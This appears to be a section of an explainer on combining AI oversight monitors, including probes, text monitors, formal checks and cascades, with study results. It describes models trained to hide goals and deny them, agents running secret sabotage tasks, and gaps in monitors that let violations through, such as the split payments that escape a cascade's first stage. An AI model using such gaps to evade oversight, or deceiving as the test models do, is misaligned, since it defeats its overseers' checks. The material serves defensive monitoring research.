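The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. A monitor can be wrong about a violation only by passing it, so the figure doesn't give the chance that a second monitor repeats the first one's miss. The study does show that choosing models from different developers is not enough to make their errors independent. When Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key, the scores were too high for less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the grading model, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

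*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research institute Gradient Institute, makes the wider point that agreement among similar models can look like successful checking when all of them are wrong. Gradient Institute bases this mainly on the study by Kim and colleagues, and recommends adding human review, rule-based checks and models with different training histories. How much a second monitor adds can depend heavily on the errors it shares with the first. Suppose that one monitor has passed a session and a second, which passes 99% of harmless sessions, passes it too. If the second monitor misses 10% of the violations that the first one missed, the odds of a violation fall to about a tenth of what they were after the first check. If it misses 68% of them, as in the earlier example of two monitors with the same hard cases, the odds fall by less than a third.

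### Probes compared with text monitors

A probe learns from labelled examples of a model's activations, unlike detectors of unusual computation, which learn only from trusted examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that what a probe can add is limited in theory, because a fixed model calculates its activations from its input, and anyone with the model and the full input could recover the same information. In practice, a probe can still be useful because it reads results that a text monitor would have to calculate itself. It can also help when the text monitor lacks part of the input, or when the same words mean different things coming from different models.

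Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested the last possibility in *Telling FIBS*, using models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models gave the same denial about the same goal, but only one had that goal. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts contained nothing a text monitor could use to tell the two models apart. A probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones.

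The researchers trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Most of these statements contradicted something earlier in the transcript. The researchers then tested whether the probes could detect sabotage by agents told to pursue a secret side task. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

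On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was much larger at a false positive rate of 1%. For one agent, running on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a text monitor running on Kimi K3.

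Several features of the test favoured the probes. The text monitors did not receive the agent's reasoning or its system prompt (its standing instructions), while the activations the probes read reflected everything the agent had been told. Steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting a secret instruction, but signs of the side task in the activations could still help it recognise later steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds on the test data. Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the test is weak evidence of how well those models can judge a trace.

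Asking the model directly can work about as well as a probe. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908, while comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" scored 0.913. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report a similar result in *Did you lie?* for a lie detector that asks a model 50 unrelated questions and classifies the probabilities of its answers. When they used activations from one layer instead, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76. A monitor that has only the transcript lacks both the probabilities and the activations, but the probabilities are simpler to collect.

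Earlier comparisons also disagree. Hollinsworth and colleagues count the 2025 study *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* among those in which probes did at least as well as text monitors. They also cite a study in which access to a model's internals did not help an agent that audits models. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective on hidden goals, but report that their own probes, trained on more varied data, worked on most of the same models.

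Probes may be especially useful when a text monitor shares the watched model's false belief or bias. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Chinese-developed models 90 politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe distinguished clearly false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that a Chinese-developed text monitor would accept the false answers.

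A probe can only detect a falsehood that the model represents as false at that moment. One model secretly promoted a cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing with the probe.

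### Alarming words and ignored rules

A probe may respond to the same surface features as a simple text classifier. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares the two on XSTest, a benchmark in which harmful and harmless requests contain similar alarming words. Probes on four models reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best word-based classifier reached 0.728. On requests from another benchmark, the probes' margin over a word-based classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

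Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested whether detectors that check compliance with a written rule use the rule. In one example, a company keeps personal data for 400 days although the rule allows only 90. A guard model correctly flags the case, but it also flags the case when the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

To rule out shortcuts, they built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios. For the invoice agent, one rule might require payment in full and the other payment in instalments:

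| | Agent pays in full | Agent pays in instalments |
|---|---|---|
| Rule requires full payment | complies | violates |
| Rule requires instalments | violates | complies |

Each payment complies with one rule and violates the other, so a detector that ignores the rule can do no better than guess. Every fast detector that Sadhu and colleagues tested failed this way, including their own probe. One guard model cited the position of the relevant clause correctly at least 91% of the time, yet rarely changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the clause for one that permitted the behaviour. Only a language model reasoning step by step avoided the problem.

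The probe looked much better by ordinary measures. It reached an AUROC of 0.952 on compliance cases like those used to calibrate it. When the researchers held out each of 11 datasets in turn, its average AUROC fell to 0.728, the same as that of a classifier that counted words. The probe still did much better on the held-out compliance cases, scoring 0.783 against the word counter's 0.523.

Such a probe and a fast guard model use different technologies but have the same blind spot. A formal check doesn't share it, because changing the rule changes the calculation. The formal check is therefore a better second monitor than the probe for a policy that can be written as an exact rule.

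### How much the original run matters

If probes work because a model's activations record why it acted, they should do much better on the original activations than on activations from a later rereading of the transcript. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this on four Qwen and Gemma models. In the main task, the user hinted at an answer, and the model then judged whether someone in an online anecdote had behaved badly. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

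The researchers trained separate monitors on the original activations and on three altered versions. In the first, the model processed a paraphrase of the exchange. In the second, it processed the same words as a single block of text, and in the third, it processed the original exchange with an added note that this was a replay. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3 14B:

| What the monitor used | AUROC |
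|---|---|
| The model's own answer when asked directly | 0.64 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 |
| Probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run | 0.92 |
| Same words in one block | 0.95 |
| Replay with a note | 0.95 |
| Original activations | 0.96 |

The original activations gave the best average result for every model and task, but they beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. They helped more on examples where rewording the question changed whether the hint mattered. The answer probabilities were a much weaker guide on those examples.

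A provider could therefore replay stored transcripts through the same model and lose little accuracy. That doesn't mean a separate language model reading the text would do as well, because all three altered versions still used the watched model's own activations. The tasks also allowed only two answers and no written reasoning, so the result may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

### Rules for combining monitors

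The simplest ways to combine two monitors are to raise an alarm if either one flags a session or only if both do. Suppose the vendor with a million sessions, 100 of them bad, has two monitors that each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The table compares independent errors with shared ones. In the shared case, both monitors miss the same 6.8% of violations, as in the earlier example, and half of each monitor's false alarms are also raised by the other.

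| Alarm rule | Independent errors: violations caught | False alarms | Shared errors: violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor only | 90 | 9,999 | 90 | 9,999 |
| Either monitor | 99 | 19,898 | 93 | about 15,000 |
| Both monitors | 81 | 100 | 87 | about 5,000 |

Shared errors weaken the main benefit of each rule. "Either" finds fewer additional violations, and "both" removes far fewer false alarms.

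The table also shows why a fair comparison has to hold the total false positive rate fixed. With shared errors, "either" catches three more violations but raises 5,000 more false alarms. If the vendor could get the same result by lowering the first monitor's threshold, the second monitor would have added nothing. The comparison should also account for cost, because the money for a second monitor could instead pay for a stronger first one.

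A weighted score uses more of the available information:

z = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two monitors' scores and α is the weight on the first. Suppose that each monitor scores sessions from 0 to 10 and normally raises an alarm at 7. A session that scores 6 on both would pass under either of the simple rules. If harmless sessions rarely score 6 on both monitors, a threshold of 5.5 on the average could flag this session without raising more false alarms overall. If the monitors respond to the same features, the second 6 adds little evidence.

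In a cascade, a cheap monitor decides which cases an expensive one reads. If the first stage costs c₁ per case, sends on a share e of them, and the second stage costs c₂, then

average cost = c₁ + e·c₂.

If the first stage passes on a share r₁ of the violations, and the second flags a share r₂ of those it receives, recall is r₁·r₂, which can't exceed r₁ however good the second stage is. Suppose the vendor's first stage passes on 5% of sessions, including 95 of the 100 bad ones. The language model reads about 50,000 sessions instead of a million, but even a perfect model would miss the other five bad ones. Checking a random 10,000 of the remaining sessions would probably find none of them.

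The choice of first stage can therefore undo the benefit of combining different kinds of monitor. If a formal check forwards only sessions with a single payment above €5,000, the language model never reads the session in which the invoice agent made three payments of €4,000. The same check would do no harm if the language model read every session.

### Cascades that start with a probe

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. A probe uses about a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor, because it reuses activations the watched model has already computed. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

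They then sent the conversations with mid-range probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. For most of the language models, the combination ranked conversations better than either monitor alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The combination did not beat the strongest language model, but it came close for much less money. A specially trained 8-billion-parameter model did as well alone as it did combined with the probe, when it read only the 40% of conversations the probe was least certain about.

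Google DeepMind developed similar probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a prompt asking it to classify each request:

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
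| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Misses, short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Misses, harmful requests in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Misses, harmful conversations over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.0% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

The simple probe averages over the whole prompt, so a short request among hundreds of thousands of words hardly affects its score. The selected probe uses the highest score from any group of ten neighbouring tokens. In the last row, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss, because harmful requests are rare.

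The selected probe and Flash had different weaknesses, so combining them could help. The researchers' cascade clears requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash for a decision. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone. Another setting cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and still had a lower error. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The work informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

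### Anthropic's combined classifiers

The clearest evidence that a probe complements a language model comes from Anthropic's work on blocking information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, along with two separate classifiers made from smaller language models. They used about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain such information, and tuned each monitor and each combination to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

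The probe and the larger classifier together let through fewer harmful answers than the two classifiers together, and used less compute. The probe's ranking of the attempts also differed more from the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's ranking did. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference came from how they worked. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

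For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they built a cascade. The probe checks every exchange, and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads those with high scores. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges. Testers also tried to get past this system and three others:

| System | Relative computing cost | Real requests refused | Serious failures found |
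|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. It also had the lowest failure rate, but the counts are too small to show that it was safer. It failed once in 198,000 attempts, and the two-classifier cascade's failure rate would produce 1.7 failures on average in that many attempts, so the difference could be due to chance. The last system also refused more real requests than the cascade. For both reasons, the experiment at a fixed refusal rate is better evidence of a gain in accuracy.

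### A good score and a usable alarm

Many of these comparisons use AUROC, which averages over every possible threshold, while a company has to choose one. Gao set thresholds intended to keep false alarms within 5%, using cases separate from the test data, and then measured recall for text features, activations and both together:

| What the monitor had to predict | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
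| Whether a request is high-stakes | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will carry out a hidden instruction | 5% | 5% | 3% |

Combining text and activations worked better than either alone in the first task. In the second, it improved on text alone but not on activations alone, and in the third it improved on neither. The text monitor in the first task used only word patterns, so the gain there does not show what a probe would add to a language model. In the other two tasks, the text monitor included forecasts by a language model with 14 billion parameters.

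The combined monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but missed more than a third of them. The gap between AUROC and detection rate was wider in the third task, where another activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt.

The two numbers differ partly because each case contained up to ten attempts by the agent, and a false alarm on any of them counted against the limit. False alarms accumulate over attempts, as they do over the actions in an auto mode session. If the false alarms are independent, keeping the rate for the whole case at 5% requires a rate of about 0.5% per attempt. A monitor that ranks most attempts well can still fail at a threshold that strict.

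A threshold can also stop working when the cases change. In the same task, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test cases. Even when the cases stay the same, setting a strict threshold takes many harmless examples. By the same calculation as for rare events, you need at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 5%, and about 30,000 for the 0.01% rate that would suit the invoice vendor. Gao had only 23 harmless cases for a fourth task, on web agents, so set no threshold for it.

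### All three kinds under one limit

*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* reports that combining three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as combining three identical ones, even though all the monitors ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Different instructions and training can evidently make monitors built on the same model more useful together.

None of these studies combines a language model, a formal check and an anomaly detector under a fixed limit on total false alarms. The evidence for mixing all three therefore comes from studies of one or two kinds, mostly on different tasks. A direct test would run every combination on the same sessions, with the same false-alarm limit and budget, and compare the results with spending the whole budget on the best language model. It would also need violations that nobody had written a rule for, or the formal check would have an unfair advantage.

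The limit would affect the three kinds of monitor differently. Suppose the invoice vendor accepts false alarms on 0.1% of harmless sessions. A formal check on the total paid per invoice might use a tenth of that allowance and leave the rest for the language-model monitor. An anomaly detector that flags 1% of harmless sessions would exceed the limit tenfold if each flag raised an alarm. The vendor could instead add the detector's score to the language-model monitor's score, or use it to select sessions for a stronger model to read more closely while the ordinary monitor still reads every session.
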